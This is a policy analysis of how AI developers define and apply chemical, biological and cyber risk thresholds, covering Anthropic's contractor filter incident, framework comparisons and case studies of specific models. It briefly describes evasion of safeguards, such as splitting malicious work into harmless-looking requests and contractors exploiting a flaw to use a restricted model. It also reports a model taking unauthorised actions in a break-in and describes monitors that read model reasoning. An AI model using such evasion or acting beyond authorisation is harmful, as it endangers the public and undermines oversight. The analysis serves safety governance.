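An accident at Anthropic provides some evidence about how many people would seek such help if they could. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biological answers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the models without these classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors could not have screened out even the attackers relevant to CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons.

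Anthropic later used a model to screen every message people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations but no clearly concerning misuse.

This result favours the actor-based framing, because the models' abilities were unchanged and the lack of filters led to no known harm. It may show less about the general public. Even if one person in 17,000 sought dangerous help, a group of 50,000 would have about a 5% chance of including no such person. At that rate, a service with 100 million users would have nearly 6,000 of them. The contractors were also at work, where they could expect someone to read their conversations, and they may not have known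 that the filters were off.

The review could also have missed an attacker who worked for one of the vendors. Anthropic acknowledges that an attacker could probably have got such a job, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. That person's transcripts would have looked like red-teaming. If staff drew their sample from the 378 red-teaming transcripts that the model had marked, they had about an 8% chance of reading any particular one.

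In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use one of these models, Mythos Preview, without the blocking classifiers for biology. The Next Web mentions no biological misuse in that case, but the incident shows that people can gain access to restricted models without the developer's approval.

### What the records leave out

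Companies can report only the misuse that they detect on services they host. A developer can't see what people do with a model they have downloaded and run on their own computers. Some of the attackers in the September report already did some of their work where Claude's developer couldn't see it. One Chinese military researcher ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and the Yemeni engineers had built simulation tools that no longer needed Claude. Careful users of hosted models can also avoid detection by splitting a project into harmless-looking requests. One Iranian malware developer failed with nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but had more success after breaking the work into smaller sessions.

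Each company also decides which cases to publish, so differences between Anthropic's reports and OpenAI's may reflect those choices as much as differences in who uses their products. The companies have an interest in showing that their safeguards work, and they rarely describe people who tried to misuse a model and gained nothing. The reports also lack a comparison group, so when Anthropic's investigators describe uplift in speed, scale or depth, they are estimating what the same attacker would have achieved without AI, much as red-teamers do.

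The most serious harms are too rare to show which framing is more accurate. Suppose one framing implies a 2% chance each year of an AI-assisted catastrophe and the other implies 4%. The chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 94% under the lower estimate and 88% under the higher one. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should be only about 52% confident in the lower one after three such years.

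Break-ins and frauds are common enough to allow a better test of the two kinds of evaluation. Before releasing a model, a company could publish a forecast of which attackers would benefit, what they would use the model for and how much more they would achieve. Six months later, it could compare the forecast with the accounts it had banned and with break-ins recorded by independent investigators. It could also test whether forecasts that use both capability scores and attacker profiles are more accurate than forecasts that use capability scores alone.

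## How company safety frameworks define their thresholds

A trial or benchmark affects a company's decisions only if the company has a rule about which results would be too dangerous. Companies write those rules as thresholds in their safety frameworks, usually in a sentence or two. A threshold can specify an attacker, a task, a baseline and a harm. Few thresholds specify all four, and the company must decide the rest later, when a model is finished and ready for release.

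### Attackers in twelve company policies

Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as they stood on April 21, 2026. Eight policies described an attacker in some way for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse, and seven did so for hacking. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI described no attacker for either.

These counts are generous. For hacking, they include Meta's reference to software flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. Those experts are a measure of difficulty, like the experience levels that UK AISI assigns to its tasks, not potential attackers. The hacking entry for G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, mostly lists techniques such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and describes the attacker only as "determined".

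The table shows what Zhang found for five of the companies. STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Company and policy date | Attackers in CBRN misuse | Attackers in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2026 | Low- and moderate-skill actors, including small cells; high-skilled actors, including well-resourced groups | None, only the expert teams that serve as a measure of difficulty |
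| Microsoft, February 2025 | Medium-skilled actors, for example with a STEM education; experts with PhD-level education in related fields | Low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled actors; well-resourced experts |
| Amazon, February 2025 | A "non-subject matter expert" | A moderately skilled actor, for example with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking |
| Magic, July 2024 | A malicious non-expert, or an expert | A malicious expert; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million for computing power |
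| xAI, December 2025 | None | None |

Companies also label similar people differently. OpenAI would call someone with a biology degree but no laboratory experience a novice, because its definition covers anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft's example of medium skill is a STEM education, which the same person has. Amazon's policy does not specify whether a graduate is a "non-subject matter expert", but the threshold exceedance study by Amazon's team excluded people with a degree in the subject. A trial of recent biology graduates would therefore be a novice trial under OpenAI's definition and a trial of moderately skilled people under Microsoft's.

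Several companies say they want realistic tests, but vague labels also make realism hard to check. Meta's policy calls for modelling competent, motivated adversaries, taking into account their money and their access to computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. Microsoft's policy calls for testing with resources that reflect what attackers have. Zhang objects that nobody can check for realism until the company says which attackers it means. For example, whether a $10,000 test budget is enough to represent a "well-resourced" attacker depends on the figure the company has in mind.

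One advantage of a vague description is that it doesn't exclude attackers who differ slightly from it. A company that relied only on Magic's profile of an undergraduate with $1 million would have no rule for a less talented group with $5 million. It could avoid this problem by publishing several profiles for each threshold. Some companies may already have fuller profiles in internal documents, but outsiders can't compare those with the tests.

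The gaps are widest among developers that release their models' weights. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about, even though they cannot withdraw a model after release.

### OpenAI: helping people and acting alone

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each area the company tracks. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing means, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches Critical when it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well. The Critical biological threshold has two alternative conditions, which the table shows separately.

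| Threshold | Attacker | What the model does | Baseline | Associated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Gives meaningful help that enables the creation of known threats | Tools available in 2021 | More likely and more frequent attacks by non-state actors |
| Critical, biological and chemical (first condition) | Expert | Enables the development of a highly dangerous new threat | None stated | Possibly millions of deaths |
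| Critical, biological and chemical (second condition) | None | Does all the work through connected equipment, without human intervention | None stated | Possibly millions of deaths |
| High, cyber | None | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | None stated | A greater volume of existing kinds of attack |
| Critical, cyber | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None stated | Catastrophe, including from "unilateral actors" |

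OpenAI doesn't explain why only two of these five descriptions include an attacker. A likely reason is that its thresholds cover both what a model can help someone do and what it can do on its own. The same help is more useful to some people than to others, so a threshold about help has to specify who receives it. When a model does all the work, the user's skill hardly matters, so the threshold doesn't need to describe the user.

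A cyber threshold also has to cover attacks that no person ordered. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a highly capable model could cause severe cyber harm if malicious people used it or if it took unauthorised actions itself. The break-in at Hugging Face was of the second kind, so a threshold that required a human attacker would not have covered it.

Another probable reason the High biological threshold includes novices is that OpenAI tracks an area only if AI could cause "net new" harm there. This means harm that existing tools could not already produce at the same scale, for the same cost or for the same attacker. States have already developed biological weapons, so help with known weapons adds a new danger mainly when it reaches people who could not have made them before.

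These biological thresholds cover novices working on known threats and experts working on new ones, but not experts working on known threats. A model could greatly speed up trained scientists' work on a known weapon and still be below High, as long as it did not also enable novices. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the omission more explicit by including models that provide minor uplift to experts, or lower barriers for them, in its lowest CBRN tier. Researchers who think experts are the main danger would object to that ranking.

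The same document, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, also names the attacker in a threshold that previously named none. Its second cyber tier repeats most of the High threshold but specifies that the model gives substantial uplift to "small organizations", without defining "small". An evaluator who applied this strictly would limit the test budget to what such an organisation could afford, whereas the older wording implies no limit.

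*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the High cyber threshold requires automation, although AI might make human hackers far more dangerous before it could automate their attacks. The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025 was a partial example, since people still chose the targets and approved the main steps. The objection is slightly too strong, because OpenAI's text refers to removing bottlenecks "including by" automation, which allows for other ways. But its only examples involve automation, so an evaluator would have little guidance on when help for human hackers was enough to meet the threshold.

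### How OpenAI judges whether a model has crossed

Although one of the thresholds is about novices, OpenAI can decide that a model is below it without testing any novices. The company first runs automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. OpenAI describes the final decision as a holistic judgement based on all the evidence.

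In its automated tests, OpenAI also assumes an attacker, but one much more skilled than the novice in the threshold. It aims to approximate the most that attackers could get from the model. To do this, it uses a version that almost never refuses, the best available supporting software and, if it plans to release the weights, further training. Few novices could do all this themselves, but the assumption is a reasonable precaution because skilled people can build tools that novices then use.

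OpenAI regards any such test result as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use, since people may later find better techniques. According to the critique, the purpose of testing is to establish an upper bound, which a company can estimate by adding a safety buffer for future improvements. As a hypothetical example, if evaluators set the limit at a score of 60 and expected better techniques to add up to 15 points, they would require safeguards from a score of 45. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no such buffer.

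In its later document, OpenAI describes a different precaution: it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This changes when safeguards become necessary. A threshold that requires proof that a model helps novices applies only after a trial has found such help, but one that requires the company to rule it out can apply as soon as capability tests no longer do so. The exact definition of a novice then matters less than the test scores at which OpenAI considers the danger ruled out.

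OpenAI has said it will change the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still used the High and Critical levels. Some new rules already go beyond the framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule is purely capability-based because it compares a model with another model and does not refer to an attacker.

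### Google DeepMind: capabilities on a path to harm

In version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm. It then sets each threshold at the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to do so.

This definition is capability-based and its wording describes only the model, but the minimum capability it sets depends on what the attacker can already do. The model needs to supply only what the attacker lacks, which is much less for a trained biologist than for a beginner. A company that considers both attackers would therefore have to set the threshold at the lower level, where the model could supply what the biologist lacks.

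Google DeepMind considers attackers more explicitly when it decides on security. In the 2025 version of its framework, which Zhang quotes, the company reasoned that the people likely to gain most from CBRN help were "low to medium resourced actors". These people were unlikely to be as skilled at stealing the model as RAND's OC3 groups, which include cybercrime syndicates. On this reasoning, the company can use weaker security than it would need if those who gained most were also skilled thieves.

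The argument is weak because the thief and the eventual user may be different people. A criminal syndicate with no interest in biological weapons could steal a model and sell or publish it. Poorly resourced attackers would then have a copy they could not have stolen themselves. To justify the lower security level, the company would also need to show that more capable thieves were unlikely to take the model or pass it on.

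Google DeepMind considers attackers again when it judges how much risk remains after safeguards. A safeguard that stops most beginners may do little against an organised group, so the remaining risk depends partly on who is likely to attack.

### Anthropic's changing upper threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for the most serious help with weapons more than once, and the type of attacker it covers has changed too. In March 2025, the company added an upper threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, which applied to models that could substantially improve the ability of "moderately resourced state programs" to develop them (Anthropic, 2026).

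Anthropic rewrote its entire safety policy in February 2026. According to Zhang, by April the upper threshold concerned novel chemical and biological weapons, and its example of a threat actor was a moderately resourced team with expert support. The policy also mentioned better-resourced groups and, more broadly, the most plausible strong actors that no credible governance system restrains.

Replacing a state programme with a smaller team can make a threshold easier or harder to reach, depending on what the threshold requires the model to do for the attacker. Suppose a project needs ten units of expertise, a state programme has eight, a smaller team has six, and a model adds three to either. Only the state programme then has enough to succeed, so a threshold based on enabling success would be reached first for the state. But the model increases the team's expertise by 50% and the state's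 by only 38%, so a threshold based on proportional improvement would be reached first for the team.

In May 2026, Anthropic changed the threshold again, to a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. This makes the threshold more capability-based, because it now compares the model with an expert instead of measuring how much a particular kind of group would gain. Anthropic explains only that the revision should "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording implies that the shortage of people with rare skills is the main thing preventing novel weapons.

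The change makes testing more practical because evaluators can compare a model with individual specialists on safe tasks, whereas no company could recruit a state weapons programme for a trial. Anthropic's plant biology exercise came close to such a comparison, but people directed the model throughout. A fuller test of substitution would also need results from the model working alone.

The main criticism is that the wording leaves out other routes to harm. A programme that already employs the necessary experts might use a model to finish in one year instead of five, which would increase the danger even though the model replaced no one. Another group might get modest help with dozens of ordinary tasks, none of which requires a rare specialist. Under the 2025 wording, either case could have counted as a substantial improvement in a state programme's abilities.

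Anthropic's threshold has some support, since a model good enough to replace scarce experts would probably also help those experts. But a model can save an expert a great deal of time without being able to do the expert's job, so if speeding up existing programmes is dangerous, that danger could arrive before any model reaches the new threshold. Whether this matters in practice depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets "functionally substitute".

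The timing of the change also gave critics a reason for suspicion. Zhang notes that Anthropic had warned in February 2026 that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible. A company that changes a threshold soon after struggling to rule it out may be fixing a badly designed rule or avoiding an inconvenient one. Outsiders can't tell which from the timing alone, but a published comparison of how the same model would fare under both wordings would help them judge.

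Anthropic's lower threshold, for non-novel weapons, remained more clearly actor-based in the April text, which referred to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate STEM degrees. Zhang found no description of a hacker in the policy, although hacking features heavily in Anthropic's reports of misuse.

### How attackers affect the safeguards

Under these frameworks, companies usually assess a model's capability first, then use assumptions about attackers to help decide how strong the safeguards must be. However, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic already refer to attackers in their thresholds. OpenAI does the same for biology, but its testing still begins with the model.

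The pattern is clearer in the rules about safeguards, where protections can depend on the user even when the model's capability stays the same. Zhang's survey lists "terrorists" and "professional hackers" among OpenAI's descriptions of attackers, but both terms come from an appendix about safeguards, not from the thresholds. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to rely partly on "trust-based access", which means giving a model only to people who are unlikely to misuse it. In 2024, Anthropic similarly proposed adjusting safeguards for partners after checking their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work.

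A company can also weaken the protection it requires without changing a threshold, by narrowing the set of attackers it must defend against. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, the set of security measures it requires for models above certain thresholds. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, but employees with legitimate access may be among the hardest people to stop from stealing a model.

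The number of attackers matters as well as their type. The evidence OpenAI accepts for its safeguards includes how often people found jailbreaks (ways to get a model to ignore its restrictions) in earlier releases. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that a low rate is reassuring only if the company can tolerate a few successful attackers. If a hundred determined teams try and safeguards stop 99% of them, one team gets through on average. That may be acceptable if each team could cause only limited harm, but not if one could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but doesn't state how many successful attackers would be too many.

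OpenAI also uses a different baseline for safeguards than for the threshold. It decides whether a model meets the High biological threshold by comparing it with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot change the result. But if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

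### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have made some of this documentation a legal matter. Neither appears to require every threshold to mention an attacker. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with both, but the framework's highest cyber tier mentions no attacker. This reflects OpenAI's reading of the rules, and a regulator could read them differently. According to Zhang, governments have so far mostly required companies to be transparent about CBRN and cyber risks instead of prescribing technical methods.

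OpenAI's newer legal document uses a much lower standard of harm than its 2025 framework, which counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The legal document covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. However, its highest cyber and CBRN tiers are almost word for word the same as the 2025 framework's Critical thresholds.

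This suggests that OpenAI did not follow Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to calculate capability thresholds from a limit on harm. If it had, a much stricter limit would probably have lowered the thresholds. Alternatively, any model that could cause the smaller harm might also be able to cause the larger one. That might be true of a self-directed cyberattack on critical systems, but it is less plausible when a model helps novices, who might manage a small attack long before a large one. OpenAI (2026) states that the older framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so the company seems to have fitted its existing thresholds to the new legal definitions.

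### The missing link between uplift and harm

Outside reviewers complain that companies do not publish how they use a measured improvement in an attacker's abilities to estimate harm. Zhang cites earlier reviews that found gaps in how companies identify the sources of danger and no explicit numerical limits on risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, lists help to novices in one column and more frequent attacks in the next, with no estimate of how many novices would attack or how often they would succeed.

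The missing link can greatly change the expected number of attempted attacks. The critique of OpenAI's framework notes that the High biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Suppose that ten million people have the relevant background and that one in 100,000 of those able to carry out an attack would attempt one in a given year. If the model enables 0.01% of the ten million, it creates 1,000 capable people and an average of one attempt every hundred years, whereas if it enables all of them, the average is a hundred attempts every year.

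Companies have good reason to withhold some details, because a full account of how an attack could succeed might help someone carry it out. They also don't know how many people would try. But they could still publish the share of novices they would consider too high, the number of attackers they assume, and the range of harm they expect. Publishing these figures would reveal nothing about how to make a weapon, and outsiders could check whether the threshold followed from them.

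Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has required Risk Reports, which the company says "quantify risk across all our deployed models". In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of those reports and to approve the reviewers. A reviewer with access to the threat models could check the link between uplift and harm without publishing the dangerous details. The public would still have to rely on the reviewer's judgement unless the company also released its main assumptions.

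## How the thresholds were applied to actual models

A threshold defines what would be too dangerous, but a company must also decide how much proof it needs before acting. AI companies have often added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, even though they hadn't found that it had.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. ASL-3 was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic STEM backgrounds obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but its policy also required ASL-3 for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold, as its *Activating ASL3 protections* explains.

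Anthropic made part of the decision before it finished testing. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous top model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold not to need these protections, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for weapons work. Anthropic then decided to apply the protections to its next top model even if it had not established that they were needed, because it wanted them ready in time and expected to learn from running them.

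Opus 4 clearly outscored Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the stand-in tasks, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic also used a trial in which participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had internet access, and the others had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives the results.

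| Participants used | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's limit was 2.8 times the control group's average score of 25%, or 70%. The margin around Opus 4's score extends to 76%, while the margin around Sonnet 4's extends only to 53%. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the older protections. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, Opus 4's ratio would have been exactly 2.8.

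The trial was therefore better evidence for clearing Sonnet 4 than for restricting Opus 4. Opus 4 scored below the limit, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. If Anthropic had required proof that a model would enable someone to succeed, it would have kept the older protections for both models.

Beliefs about attackers had more influence on the choice of safeguards. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said the specific risk was a novice terrorist making a far more destructive weapon than would otherwise be possible. Anthropic's advisers thought such a person would need help many times over a long project, so the company concentrated on "universal" jailbreaks, which work on almost any question, and worried less about someone extracting a single fact. It added classifiers that block dangerous answers,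 at first only for biological weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to stop sophisticated non-state groups from stealing the model.

Anthropic called the decision provisional and said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later, it still reported significant uncertainty about how much risk Opus 4 posed.

### ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

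OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a system that could browse websites, run code and carry out long tasks by itself. It rated the system High in biology and chemistry and presented the rating as a precaution. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for that rating. It also added monitors that checked conversations for dangerous biology.

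OpenAI had prepared before this decision, too. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough technical knowledge of some CBRN scenarios to reach an "early warning" level, which the company sets below the threshold. It added precautions while it continued its assessment. An early warning gives a company a reason to act on an uncertain result without declaring that the model has crossed the threshold.

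OpenAI and Google DeepMind made these decisions while Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices was still running. The results did not arrive until February 2026 and were inconclusive about smaller effects. Both companies based their decisions on their models' capabilities and on a judgement about how a novice might use them.

### How later Claude models inherited the decision

After Opus 4, Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for any model with similar or greater general capabilities. It compared models using automated tests and did not repeat the two-day planning trial for Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026. Anthropic said it reserved such trials for models below the frontier, where it needed a more thorough assessment to decide which protections to apply.

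A smaller model can therefore be exempted from the stricter protections based on a trial, while a larger model receives them because its test scores resemble those of Opus 4. Skipping a new trial saves money where the answer seems obvious. But the assessment of the most capable models then depends on a 2025 trial of an older model, and on the assumption that models with higher scores help an attacker at least as much.

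Some automated tests still separated models with ASL-3 protections from those with the older ones. On one long virology task, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76, below Anthropic's mark of 0.80, and it kept the older protections. Sonnet 4.5, which had ASL-3 protections, scored 0.89. The VCT was not useful for this because even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had cleared for the older protections, scored 39.7% on a version with images, well above the human experts' average. Anthropic reported VCT scores only to show the trend.

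The February report concluded that models under ASL-3 "potentially" met CB-1, the threshold for help with known weapons. Anthropic gave three reasons for its uncertainty, none of which a higher test score would resolve: it did not know enough about attackers' characteristics and skills, experts disagreed about the importance of tacit knowledge, and safe test tasks were only substitutes for the dangerous work.

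Even so, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". That rating depended mainly on safeguards and on how attackers would try to get around them. The company assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so an occasional lapse in the safeguards would be of limited use. It had found no publicly known universal jailbreaks since May 2025, although it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the ones that researchers reported privately.

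Anthropic acknowledged that it could be wrong about the need for sustained help. Someone might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without returning to the model. In that case, a brief lapse in the safeguards could matter much more, and the company said it would have less confidence in them.

In the February report, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 did not meet CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. It still rated the risk from novel weapons as "low", one step worse than the risk from known weapons, and with "substantial uncertainty". The rating was worse because Anthropic's strongest safeguards were aimed at known weapons, while for novel weapons it relied on the model's limited abilities, and because novel weapons could do more damage.

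Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on automated questions about creative biological engineering, while people with doctorates scored 0.14. It also passed the upper mark on three of six computational biology tasks. Experts kept the overall assessment below CB-2 because they found that the model worked quickly and broadly but did not consistently produce new insights, a limit that was not obvious from the automated tests. Anthropic added that it had not yet developed detailed threat models of which kinds of help would matter most for novel weapons.

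### Mythos Preview: high scores and incomplete plans

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The table shows the main biological evidence and the level at which Anthropic would have considered each result notable.

| Evidence | Threshold | Notable level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone on two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
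| Model alone on virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221 or more | 0.574 |
| Experts' ratings of uplift, from 0 to 4 | CB-1 | Median of 2 or more | 2 |
| Biologists writing a protocol with the model | CB-1 | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | 4.3 |
| Experts' ratings of uplift, from 0 to 4 | CB-2 | A rating of 4 from at least a third | None |
| Biologists planning a catastrophic scenario with the model | CB-2 | One credible plan with substantial help from the model | None |
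| Model alone on designing biological sequences | CB-2 | Above the 75th percentile of human specialists, then above the best | Passed only the first |

Most of the evidence on CB-1, including test scores and expert opinion, pointed towards danger. The exception was a trial in which people had to write a protocol and nobody wrote a complete one. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether the model passed CB-1. The test scores and expert opinion were enough to justify caution despite the trial result, so the company applied strong classifiers and restricted access.

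The trial also tested CB-1 indirectly, because its participants had doctorates in biology and the threshold concerns people with undergraduate-level backgrounds. Their failures make it less likely that someone with less training would have written a complete protocol. But "significant help" could mean bringing such a person closer to success, and the trial did not measure how much closer the model would bring them.

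For CB-2, the human evidence led Anthropic to conclude that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold, because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad ones. These weaknesses appeared in the experts' conversations and in the flawed plans. The sequence-design test alone would have been less reassuring, since the model outperformed at least three-quarters of the 57 human specialists it was compared with.

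Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview had not crossed the CB-2 threshold depended on its interpretation of the threshold as well as on evidence. The company said that, on a very literal reading, the model and many others already gave the relevant attackers "significant help" by making them more productive. It instead took CB-2 to require a major change in what attackers could do, such as the change that continuous access to a world-leading expert would bring. It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so the following month.

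The assessment was harder because Mythos Preview scored too high on many of Anthropic's most concrete tests for them to be informative. The remaining evidence was more subjective, including reports from users inside the company and attempts to spot a change in the rate of progress. Anthropic also said it would put less emphasis on "ruling in" and "ruling out" capabilities. If its safeguards already kept the risk low, it might give less detail on whether a model had crossed a threshold, because the answer would matter less.

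### The August report: numbers for attackers

The CB-2 decision was much less clear for the next major model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic treated it as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not cross CB-2, but added that without safeguards it could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. This goes further than April's concession about general productivity. It would have been hard to explain why Mythos 5 was below the threshold under the earlier wording, which referred to significant help.

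Anthropic launched Fable 5, the model for general release, with almost all biology queries blocked, without waiting for a CB-2 finding. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies this partly by citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. State attackers could also disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic's belief about who might use the model thus supported a much broader restriction than it had chosen for Opus 4, when it was thinking mainly of novices.

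According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that the company's models might provide significant uplift to relevant attackers but did not meet the revised threshold. The report also gave rough probabilities for an attack with novel weapons. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses these estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

| Step | Anthropic's estimate |
|---|---|
| A given threat actor makes an attempt | 1–10% |
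| An attempt succeeds in producing the weapon | 1–10% |
| Someone uses the weapon, or it escapes, within a decade | 5–20% |

Multiplying the lowest figures gives a chance of one in 200,000 per actor, and multiplying the highest gives one in 500. If there are about ten such actors, these figures produce the report's overall range of one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. Testing a model could not narrow most of that gap, because most of it comes from uncertainty about how many groups would try and what they would do with a weapon.

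Mowshowitz thinks several of the estimates are too low. Large states that expected to succeed would be more likely to try, and the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps. Mowshowitz also objects to treating one in 50 as the high end when the inputs are so uncertain.

Even a probability of one in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year, implies a large expected harm for a risk described as low. Anthropic's February report cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. A 0.2% annual chance of a loss that size has an expected cost of $32 billion a year. The novel weapons in this threat model could do far more damage.

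The August report also raised Anthropic's rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. Anthropic made the change after discovering that biological filters had been off for contractors. The February rating had relied on safeguards that were not running everywhere Anthropic thought they were. Anthropic's assessment of the models' capabilities had not changed, and it had found no attacker.

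Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. It had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and had treated Mythos 5 as if it had. It judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2.

The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably does not meet CB-2 but criticises how much the conclusion depends on a few people's opinions. It notes that some evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also estimates that human participants in the sequence-design test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. The reviewers found no sign that Anthropic had asked outsiders to check the biological and chemical assessment before release, although it had done so for some other risks.

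That criticism is more serious for an expert judgement than for a benchmark score, because outsiders can rerun a benchmark but cannot check whether three experts were too generous or too strict without seeing the conversations. An independent assessor with access to the unpublished material could check this, and the reviewers point to SecureBio's assessment of a recent Risk Report as an example to follow.

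### Astra and a threshold without an attacker

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations over the preceding few days and on experts' assessments.

This account included no trial with hackers, and none was necessary, because the Critical cyber threshold describes only the model's own performance. A test of the model alone is much more direct evidence of whether the model meets that threshold than a virology score is of what a novice could do.

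The safeguards also differed from those for biology because the danger could begin inside the company. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights, and monitored it whenever it acted as an agent, including during training and evaluation. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and could trigger a response to interrupt risky activity. OpenAI said Astra had not been involved in the Hugging Face break-in, but the incident had shown why a company might need such controls before release.

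OpenAI was cautious at first, and later testing led it to conclude, by the time it released Astra in September, that the model met the Critical threshold. This conclusion still required judgement, because the threshold refers to hardened systems and Irregular's attacks on fully hardened targets had failed. If OpenAI had required every test to agree, it would have kept the lower rating.

### What "cannot rule out" requires

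Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a capability test can trigger caution if its result removes the previous reason for thinking that attackers would fail, even when it does not show that any attacker would succeed.

The phrase leaves out how sure a company must be. Ruling something out with certainty is impossible, so the company has to choose a probability that it is willing to ignore. In principle, that probability depends on what the safeguards cost and how much harm they would prevent:

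Add safeguards if: chance the model is over the threshold × harm prevented if it is > cost of the safeguards

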